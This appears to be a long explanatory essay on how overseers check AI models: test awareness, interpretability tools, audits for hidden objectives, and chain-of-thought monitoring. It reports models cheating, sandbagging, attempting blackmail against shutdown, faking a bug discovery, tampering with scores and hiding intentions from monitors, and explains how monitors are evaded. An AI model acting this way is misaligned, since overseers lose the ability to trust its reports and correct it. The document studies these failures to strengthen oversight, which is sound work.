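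*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that measured the effect by giving Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 had cheated about a third as often as the next best model, which at first looked like a great improvement in honesty, but it then cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. Anyone who had seen only the benchmark results would have thought the model more honest than it was. Peralice calls the results tentative, since the work took a couple of days and the comparison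 covers one task, chosen because it was likely to show an effect.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI compared whether six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases, but their success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. What they thought the test was for seems to explain the gap. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, which would make ignoring the warning the right answer. The researchers caution that the test and real cases match only approximately and that six models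 is a small sample.

These results rule out a simple correction, such as doubling the measured rate of bad behaviour, because the effect of test awareness varies with the model and with its guess about the examiner's intentions. More realistic tests help for a while, but OpenAI has found that a setting that fools one generation of models may look artificial to the next. It also found that models can recognise even replays of real conversations when simulated tools respond inconsistently. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company also considers the possibility that a model might deliberately underperform to be deployed or to reduce monitoring.

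Hsu and Arnesen's method compares tests with records of real use to show how far the tests mislead, which suggests that overseers can partly correct the errors of outside observation without looking inside the model. This works for failures that are common enough to count and mild enough to recover from, such as ignored warnings in a programming tool. It doesn't help with a failure that has never happened in real use and must not happen even once. For such a failure, evidence from inside the model about whether it has recognised a test would be very useful, if the methods for obtaining that evidence are reliable.

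## How much of a model's internal workings can be read

Researchers can already get some evidence from inside a model about whether it has recognised that it is being tested. How far an overseer should rely on this evidence depends on the method. The main interpretability methods all start from a network's activations. Some detect a single property that a researcher has chosen in advance. Others list the active concepts, change one of them, or trace the steps that led to one answer.

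### Probes

Suppose engineers want to know whether the self-driving car's network has registered a child. They run images with and without children through the network, record the activations h₁ to hₙ at one layer, and fit weights w and a constant b so that the score

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

comes out high for images with children and low for the rest. Such a linear probe costs almost nothing to run, since each new image needs only one weighted sum, and the engineers can set an alarm for scores above some threshold.

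To train a probe, researchers must know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it. This is easy when the probe is meant to detect children in a self-driving car's network, but hard when it is meant to detect deception, because researchers usually have to stage the deception and hope that a model's activations look similar when it deceives someone unprompted. A probe may also pick up information that the network encodes but does not use. For example, the car's network might detect every child without using that information to steer.

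*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested probes against opponents who wanted them to fail. One team trained a set of language models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities during tests. The others were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and got most of the models wrong. Its deception probes did better than reading transcripts and correctly flagged a sandbagging model, but the harmless habits also triggered them, and the team found it hard to know when to trust them. The most effective technique was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question, which does not require reading activations. This restored a sandbagging model's full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too.

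### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to find concepts that nobody has named beforehand. It is a second, simpler network, which researchers train on activations recorded from a large amount of text. It converts each set of activations h into a much longer list of numbers f, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of many non-zero numbers at once. Each d is a direction in the activations, so it is a candidate feature. To label one, researchers (or another AI model) read the passages where its number is highest and describe what those passages have in common. In the example of the child, the cyclist and the cone, an ideal autoencoder would recover all three directions from two neurons.

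Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes what his company found this way in a 2025 essay. According to Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, its researchers identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One was the concept of hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively, and another was genres of music that express discontent. But he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures the share found is

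30,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.03

or about 3%. The billion is only an estimate, and a medium-sized model may contain more, so the true share could well be lower. If every feature were equally likely to turn up, an overseer worried about one particular dangerous feature would have about a 3% chance of finding it in the catalogue. The odds are probably worse for a feature that is rarely active, because the training text contains few examples of it.

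Some of the candidates may also not be features that the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, applied autoencoders to networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well on the usual automatic measures of quality as features from trained networks. A high score therefore does not establish that researchers have found something the model learned.

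These flaws would matter less if the features helped in practice. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the features helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which need much less computation, and the team gave its basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at the ICML conference that year, reports that autoencoders sometimes beat simple methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a combination of simple methods brought no consistent improvement.

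These comparisons somewhat favour probes, because in each one the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect. Autoencoders should be most useful when nobody knows what has gone wrong, but even the "toxic persona" feature came from models that OpenAI's researchers already knew were misaligned.

### Changing a feature and tracing a computation

Finding that a feature is active when a model mentions bridges does not establish that it causes the model to do so. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activations while the model is running:

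h ← h + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. In Anthropic's best-known demonstration, "Golden Gate Claude", researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of the company's model, which then brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

Steering gives good evidence that a direction affects behaviour, but it can push a model into states that never occur in normal use. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) steered models towards honesty to try to elicit descriptions of their hidden behaviours. The models often described misalignment they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads.

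An attribution graph traces the steps behind one answer. Researchers start with a prompt and the features active while the model answers it. For each pair of features, they estimate how much the earlier one contributed to the later one, then discard the weak links and draw the rest as a diagram. Amodei gives the example of asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers also used this method to discover that Claude's account of how it adds two numbers was false.

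An overseer could learn a lot from such a diagram of a disputed loan decision, but it covers only one prompt, and the next applicant's may set off a different chain. The diagram also has the gaps and errors of the features it is made from. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which describes the addition experiment, says that the diagrams gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tested. At about the same time, Amodei wrote that researchers had found a small number of circuits by hand, and that he expected there to be millions. Anthropic was working on ways to automate the search.

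### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that takes less compute in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their "Jacobian lens" turns the activations at any layer into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output, whether or not it does.

To build the lens, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations h at one layer changes the final layer's activations, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average this over a thousand texts:

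J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Averaging separates a model's general readiness to say a word from how it is using that word in one text. Multiplying h by J, and then by the weights the model uses to turn final activations into words, gives each word a score. In effect, each word has its own direction, and its score is roughly the overlap between that direction and h. In a network with two neurons, if the direction for "fake" were (1, 1) and the direction for "road" were (1, −1), activations of (2, 1) would give "fake" a score of 3 and "road" a score of 1, so "fake" would rank higher.

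The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing it down. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the text the model was writing. In another experiment, the model was told to think of a sport and silently chose soccer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model reported that it had been thinking of rugby.

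The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain's many specialised processes share a small "global workspace" whose contents people can report and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have developed something with a similar function. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

Their most useful finding for an overseer may be that how much of a model's activation a method explains is a poor guide to how important the explained part is. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part made of these word directions and the rest. The word part typically accounted for only 6 or 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. By the same reasoning, 3% of a model's features could be much more or much less than 3% of what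 an overseer needs.

### Evidence from inside an audit

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to study models that behave well because they recognise a test. They made Sonnet 4.5 an assistant with access to email at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. While it read the emails, the lens produced "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to testing, such as "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". After that, the model described the situation as a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

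By the usual calculation, no failures in 180 tests would have put the failure rate below about 1.7%. The internal experiment showed that this bound was wrong for a model that did not suspect a test. Removing 28 directions might also disturb the model in other ways, so the 7% figure does not measure how often it would resort to blackmail in a real company. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, often because it reasoned that blackmail was wrong. Even so, tests of inputs and outputs alone could not have provided this evidence against the 1.7% bound.

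The lens has also helped interpret conduct that was already visible in transcripts. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to transcripts from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code, inserted one itself and decided to present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it began to add the bug. In another, the model had to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that held the scores, and the lens showed "manipulation". These readouts help developers judge whether the model was confused or knew that the result was false, which matters when they decide what to fix.

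Anthropic thus now uses internal evidence in reviewing its models, as in the measurements of test awareness in Mythos 5.2. In these published examples, the evidence helps people interpret what they see in an audit, but no particular readout determines whether the company releases a model.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the lens would be enough. The lens names only concepts with a single-token name, so "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in material the model reads) appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "blackmail" might rank high because the model is considering it or because it has noticed that someone else is. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and sometimes make no sense in later ones. Most importantly, well-practised computations can bypass these word directions altogether, and a bad habit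 that training had reinforced often enough might do the same.

Developers could also weaken this evidence through training. In another experiment, the researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks and trained it to reflect on ethical principles when asked. The model then behaved better even without interruptions. On a test of whether it would admit that a bug report was fabricated, its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more active before it answered. Removing the directions for such words raised the score to 0.22, so the training seems to have worked through them. The result is encouraging, but after such training, finding "honestly" in a readout should reassure an auditor less. Amodei warns about a stronger form of this problem. He thinks developers should be very hesitant to train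 a model directly on the output of interpretability tools, because the tools would then stop being an independent check.

### Whether internal access helps auditors find hidden aims

A good way to test these methods is to hide a problem in a model and see whether investigators find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues taught a model that the systems which score AI answers have certain biases, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate, and trained it to exploit these biases while concealing that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it. Amodei writes that in an Anthropic exercise of this kind, some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools. The study shows that people can find a hidden objective in a language model, but one model and four teams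 are too few to determine how much access to the model's internals helped.

The Jacobian lens later gave a clearer sign in the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 when the model was about to answer ordinary questions, such as what 17 times 23 is. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. But the researchers knew to look for those two words. An auditor who didn't would have seen them among words like "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and might have overlooked them.

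*AuditBench* is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered every user, and others quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It did this 16 times for each model with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

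| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many varied openings of raw text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings to the model's own replies | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

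The three best tools all work without examining the model's internals. Internal tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. On these models, the five internal tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly less successful on average than it was with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders gave little overall benefit on any type of model.

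Tools that read the model's internals did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With an autoencoder, whose features for regulation and criticism of government gave it topics to ask about, it succeeded in 8. With "activation oracles", models trained to describe another model's activations in words, it succeeded in 14. But some outside tools did as well or better, with as many as 15 successful runs.

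The investigator, Haiku 4.5, often failed to identify a planted behaviour even when it had the evidence. For example, some of the models cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into their code. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed up the clue. But the planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because narrow training tends to leave a small and readable trace. A bad aim that emerges gradually over a long training run might leave a more diffuse one.

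The benchmark also does not measure how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model, which an overseer would badly need to know. Every model in it had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator could be wrong nine times out of ten without penalty.

### False alarms when bad cases are rare

Even a detector much better than any of these can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose that a probe for deception has 99% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 99% of deceptive conversations, and that it also flags 1% of honest ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, a million conversations include 100 deceptive ones. The probe flags 99 of these, together with 1% of the 999,900 honest ones, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are correct is

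99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. If a company had a million conversations a day and a person needed five minutes to check each alarm, it would need about 105 people working eight-hour shifts, and about 104 of them would spend the whole day on honest conversations. People who see a hundred false alarms for each real one may stop looking carefully.

The probe is still useful. Only about one in 990,000 of the conversations it clears is deceptive, compared with one in 10,000 before. The alarms also become much more informative if the company runs every flagged conversation through a second detector that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently. About 98 deceptive conversations and 100 honest ones would then still be flagged, so about half the alarms would be correct, and two or three people could check them. The second detector adds much less if double negatives mislead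 both.

The same detector would be far more convincing in an audit before release. If an auditor had reason to think that one new model in ten had a particular hidden aim, and the detector were equally accurate for whole models, about 92% of its alarms would be correct. A developer therefore needs several independent checks that take little compute for continuous monitoring, but a single good check could change a release decision. No published test comes close to establishing 99% sensitivity for real deception, since researchers have hardly any confirmed, naturally occurring cases to test on.

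### Complex systems that resist explanation

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published by AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that much mechanistic interpretability research starts from a mistaken assumption. This research tries to explain a model by working upwards from its features and circuits, which they compare to forecasting the weather by following every molecule in the atmosphere. Meteorologists study larger patterns, and psychologists do not explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a neural network is also a complex system, with a vast number of weak interactions, and may contain no simple mechanism to find.

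They support this with an argument about size. An advanced model's parameters take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, a far smaller model could do the same work. Any explanation people can use must therefore leave things out, mostly unusual cases, where much of the danger lies. For the self-driving car, "it brakes when it detects a pedestrian" would nearly always be true, but it would leave out the case of the child in a dinosaur costume.

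Hendrycks and Hiscott also call the returns from a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, for example, are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's decision, but a 2020 study found that some hardly changed when researchers replaced parts of the network with random values. Autoencoders can similarly score well on random networks. DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components that one 70-billion-parameter model used for a single task, but these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

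That was too harsh even in May 2025, and it is harder to defend after the blackmail experiment. Their argument about size is strong against a full explanation of a model, but an overseer often has a much smaller question, such as whether the model has recognised a test. A reliable answer to that would be valuable even if the rest of the model remained unexplained. Representation engineering, the alternative they recommend, looks for patterns across many neurons without first breaking them down into features or circuits. It also reads and changes activations, so it counts as interpretability in the broad sense and faces similar tests. Steering towards honesty, a closely related method, was the least successful tool in the *AuditBench* table. Their point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because none of the methods described so far can guarantee that a model has no rare trigger.

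### A layer of defence

Neel Nanda, a founder of mechanistic interpretability and a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts much of this criticism but draws a different conclusion. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he writes that he used to believe only interpretability could reveal whether an AI is safe, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. He now thinks this argument holds tests of behaviour to a stricter standard than interpretability. Researchers miss features, misread the ones they find and have no known answers to check their findings against. A capable system might also learn to arrange its computations in ways their tools cannot read.

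Nanda is especially doubtful about proving that something is absent. Finding a circuit for deception would tell auditors something important, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to rule it out. One reader replied that auditors who understood 99.9% could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. Another pointed out that existing explanations accounted for only about 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they covered. Nanda added that an explanation might include behaviour nobody had noticed, for example in the exact strengths of features that researchers believed they understood.

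Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Nanda instead proposes that developers combine many imperfect safeguards, including interpretability if it catches some problems that the others miss. A probe that needs little compute could monitor every conversation and trigger a more compute-intensive check when it flags something. Researchers could also use interpretability to improve tests of behaviour, for instance by making a model treat a test as real use, or to suggest explanations for strange behaviour that they then confirm by other means.

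This role fits the evidence better than either full confidence or dismissal. The arithmetic of false alarms supports it, and in the blackmail experiment an internal method improved a behavioural test. The role is modest, though, and Nanda does not expect any combination of current methods, internal or external, to be highly reliable against a system far more intelligent than people.

Amodei thinks interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" proof that an AI system is dangerous, but readers of his essay also questioned whether internal evidence would persuade anyone. One doubted that people could convince others they had found a deceptive AI without evidence from its behaviour. A regulator asked to stop a profitable product because the word "fraud" ranked highly in a middle layer would probably want to see the model commit fraud, at least in a test. Internal evidence seems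 most likely to persuade when testers use it to decide where to look and then produce the behaviour.

### Models built to be readable

Some researchers would avoid the problem by using only models that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that an explanation that always agreed with an opaque model would make that model unnecessary, and that people cannot fully trust an explanation that sometimes disagrees with it. She also denied that readable models have to be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or number of previous arrests, a short list of rules or a points score often does about as well. A more readable model also exposed the false link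 between asthma and survival from pneumonia.

Her argument is strong for bail and credit decisions, but there is no short list of rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, let alone for drafting a contract. Researchers have therefore tried to make neural networks themselves more readable. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, trained small language models in which most weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in Python code, they could isolate small circuits that people could follow from beginning to end. However, such models are less capable for the computing power they use, and the team found it difficult to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, whereas the Llama model in *AuditBench*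 has 70 billion parameters.

A bank can already choose a credit-scoring model whose workings people can read, and an authority that wants reasons for every decision could require one. No general-purpose model is readable in this way yet, so overseers can only choose between using an opaque one and using none.

### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. If the deadline is the end of 2027, about fifteen months remain.

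Researchers have made real progress since he set the goal. They can now read some of a large model's unspoken intermediate steps with little compute, and have used this to uncover a tendency to blackmail that ordinary tests had missed. But the field still seems some distance from the goal as worded. Internal tools did not detect "most" problems on *AuditBench*, where their average success was below half even on the type of model that suited them best. On the hardest type, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Detecting problems "reliably" would require known rates of missed problems and false alarms, which hardly anyone has measured for problems that arose naturally. *AuditBench* did not test the Jacobian lens, which might raise the success rates, but the researchers who built it decline to call it sufficient for monitoring.

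Anthropic may therefore meet a weaker version of its goal, in which internal methods regularly help find problems but a clean result does not prove that a model is safe. Amodei allowed more time for the full ambition, which he compared to an MRI scan that could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He bet that it would arrive within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035.

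## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it decides

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers some view of what a model is doing without waiting for better scans of its internals. This text, called a chain of thought, is mostly in ordinary English, so anyone with access can read it without special tools. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it, unlike Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, which came after it had produced the sum.

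Researchers assess a model's written reasoning for faithfulness, which is whether it reflects what drove the answer, and monitorability, which is whether a reader can detect misbehaviour from it. If a bank's model rejects an applicant because of her postcode but writes only about her income, its reasoning is unfaithful, and an auditor looking for discrimination by postcode will miss it. But a reader can catch a coding agent that writes "let's hack" before it tampers with a test, even if the text leaves out nearly everything else that led to the decision. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of faithfulness in reasoning models, cites evidence that models can also appear faithful and still be hard to monitor, because they leave out key factors.

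### Text as working memory

The main reason to expect anything useful from a chain of thought comes from how language models are built. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, set out the argument. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of network that passes activations through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes. Later layers can use the results of earlier ones, but not the reverse. The only way to get a result from the last layer back to the first is to write it down as text, which the model then reads as new input. If a model has L layers and writes n tokens, the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before is roughly

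longest chain ≈ n × L

If each layer performed one step, which is a simplification, a model with 100 layers would need at least ten passes for a calculation of 1,000 dependent steps, and it would have to write down intermediate results to carry them from one pass to the next. Working out 3² − 2 takes only a few steps, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do it without writing out the steps while copying a sentence about a painting.

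Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can understand this text by default. The second claim is less secure than the first. Models tend to use words with their ordinary meanings because they learn language from human writing, but nothing in the architecture forces them to.

Training also encourages candour in the chain of thought, because developers mostly reward the final answer and leave the text before it alone. That text can contain things the model has been trained to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. Korbak and colleagues describe a model that wrote it was transferring money "because the website instructed me to", which revealed that someone had planted instructions on the page.

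Models also write down reasoning that they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, rather than a necessity, and regard it as a weaker basis for monitoring because a habit can change. They think many of the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself off a company's servers, would need long planning and so would leave traces in the text. But they leave open whether all serious harms would. For example, an agent that already controls part of a power grid might need very little thought to cause a blackout.

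### Experiments with hints

Early experiments suggested that the written reasoning was often a rationalisation. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises two from 2023. Turpin and colleagues found that models could pick an answer based on a superficial cue in the prompt and then write an argument for it unrelated to the cue. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and found that models could still reach the correct answer, so they probably did not need all of the written reasoning.

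Those models had not been trained to reason at length. In April 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that had, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each model test questions with and without a hint about the answer. If the hint changed the model's answer, they took this as evidence that the model had used it, and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. The score was

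faithfulness = answers changed by the hint where the reasoning mentions it / all answers changed by the hint

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). So someone reading Claude's reasoning would have missed the hint's influence about three times in four. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and did not mention the hints.

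These rates may make the text look less informative than it is. Exame also describes a paper that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava presented in July 2026. It found that a hint can shape a model's written steps even if the model never mentions it. For example, a model told "a professor thinks the answer is C" might write a sound argument for C that it would not otherwise have produced. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures.

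A more basic limitation is that using a hint is easy. A model can copy the answer in a single pass and need not mention the hint, so the experiment can't measure what happens when the model has to write out its reasoning to reach an answer. Korbak and colleagues criticize faithfulness tests in general for this reason. Monitoring could work much better on difficult, multi-step misbehaviour than low scores on these tests suggest.

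Unfaithful explanations also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports them in answers to ordinary questions. One sign is that a model answers "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, answers "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, and gives a different plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason did this less, but still did it.

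### Penalising bad thoughts

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI, including Bowen Baker, tried to stop an AI agent from cheating by penalising it during training for writing that it intended to cheat. They used a second AI model to read the agent's reasoning and included its verdict in the reward. They reported in *CoT Monitoring* that a little of this training produced more capable and better aligned agents. With too much, the agents learned to leave their intentions out of the text and still cheated at a significant rate.

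Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen. Suppose honest work passes a programming test 30% of the time, cheating passes it 90% of the time, and a pass earns a reward of 1. The developers subtract 0.8 whenever the reasoning reveals cheating. The average rewards are then:

| What the agent does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
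| Cheats without writing about it | 0.9 |

At first the agent may rarely cheat without writing about it, so training mostly moves it from open cheating to honest work. But if training continues long enough for silent cheating to appear, silent cheating earns the highest reward. Incriminating thoughts would disappear in both cases, so the developers could not tell from the text alone which had happened.

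*CoT Monitoring* therefore suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax". They would avoid training that puts strong pressure on the chain of thought, and give up some of the improvement it could have brought. Amodei gave similar advice about interpretability tools.

### An opportunity that may be lost

The paper by Korbak and colleagues was an unusual joint statement. Its 41 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, writing as individuals. Neel Nanda and Dan Hendrycks, who disagree about the value of interpretability, both signed it, as did Pachocki. They called monitorability a "new and fragile opportunity" and described four ways in which developers could lose it:

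- more reinforcement learning, which rewards results and gives the model no reason to keep writing readable English
- direct training on the chain of thought, for example to make it shorter or less offensive
- indirect pressure, since the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer, and training the answer to look good may affect the reasoning too
- new architectures that let a model do more of its reasoning in activations

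Even publishing the reasoning might do harm, because if users could read every chain of thought, a company would have legal and commercial reasons to train it to look respectable. The authors made no recommendation on whether to publish it, but they asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For instance, if monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version.

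For several months afterwards, the measurements were reassuring. *Monitoring monitorability* describes a set of tests that OpenAI built. In some, a monitor (usually another AI model) has to judge whether a single change to a model's situation, such as an added hint, influenced its answer. In others, the monitor has to identify which steps the model took, or whether it cheated. The score depends on both the share of real cases that the monitor catches and the share of innocent cases that it clears, so a monitor cannot do well by flagging everything. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, most leading models were fairly monitorable, reading the reasoning nearly always worked much better than watching actions and outputs alone, and reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully.

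In March 2026, the company's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* added evidence that models could barely control what they wrote in their chains of thought. A model that cannot follow a harmless instruction about its reasoning is unlikely to be able to disguise that reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2, when told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, remarked on its mistake, and then used it four more times. Most of the models in the study followed such instructions less than 10% of the time, and further reinforcement learning made them worse at it.

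### GPT-6 Astra

That reassurance lasted about six months, until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a longer OpenAI document on the model's testing, attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought. Astra often left out the evidence a monitor needed, and sometimes wrote little or nothing. When it wrote more, most of the difference from Sol disappeared.

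In two types of test, the reasoning remained less informative even when it was long. In one, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to medical questions, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason, much as in the hint experiments. Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the patient's influence more often than Sol's did. In the other, Astra described some cheating on programming tasks as normal reorganisation of code, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not consider this proof that Astra was deliberately hiding anything.

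The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model. Together with OpenAI's own results, its findings suggest that both of the reasons for expecting informative text have become weaker:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about its reasoning (OpenAI, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows instructions about its reasoning (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
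| Length of maths problem solved half the time with no written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The instructions were of the kind GPT-5.2 had failed to follow, such as writing only in lowercase. The last row measures problems by how long they take a person to solve. Half an hour of skilled mathematical work is far more than computing 3² − 2, so many tasks that once required a model to write out its reasoning no longer do. The institute cautions that it had little time for testing and that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure. It did not test whether Astra escapes monitoring in practice. It could still generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, though it found more phrases with no clear meaning.

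When OpenAI's testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes evaded monitors that read its reasoning, though apparently not on tasks that required long reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was better at evading them in some tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes this result in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and expects that such monitoring will soon have little value where it matters.

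OpenAI argues that Astra was still safe to release because it is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol. This is relevant evidence, but the flags come from monitoring, so some of the improvement could reflect misbehaviour that had become harder to see. However, OpenAI found that Astra's misbehaviour was easier to detect from actions alone than Sol's. OpenAI also says it will limit how much worse monitoring can get unless it finds another way to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. By measuring the decline and publishing it, OpenAI did what Korbak and colleagues had asked for. They had also allowed for a developer accepting some loss of monitorability in return for a large gain in alignment.

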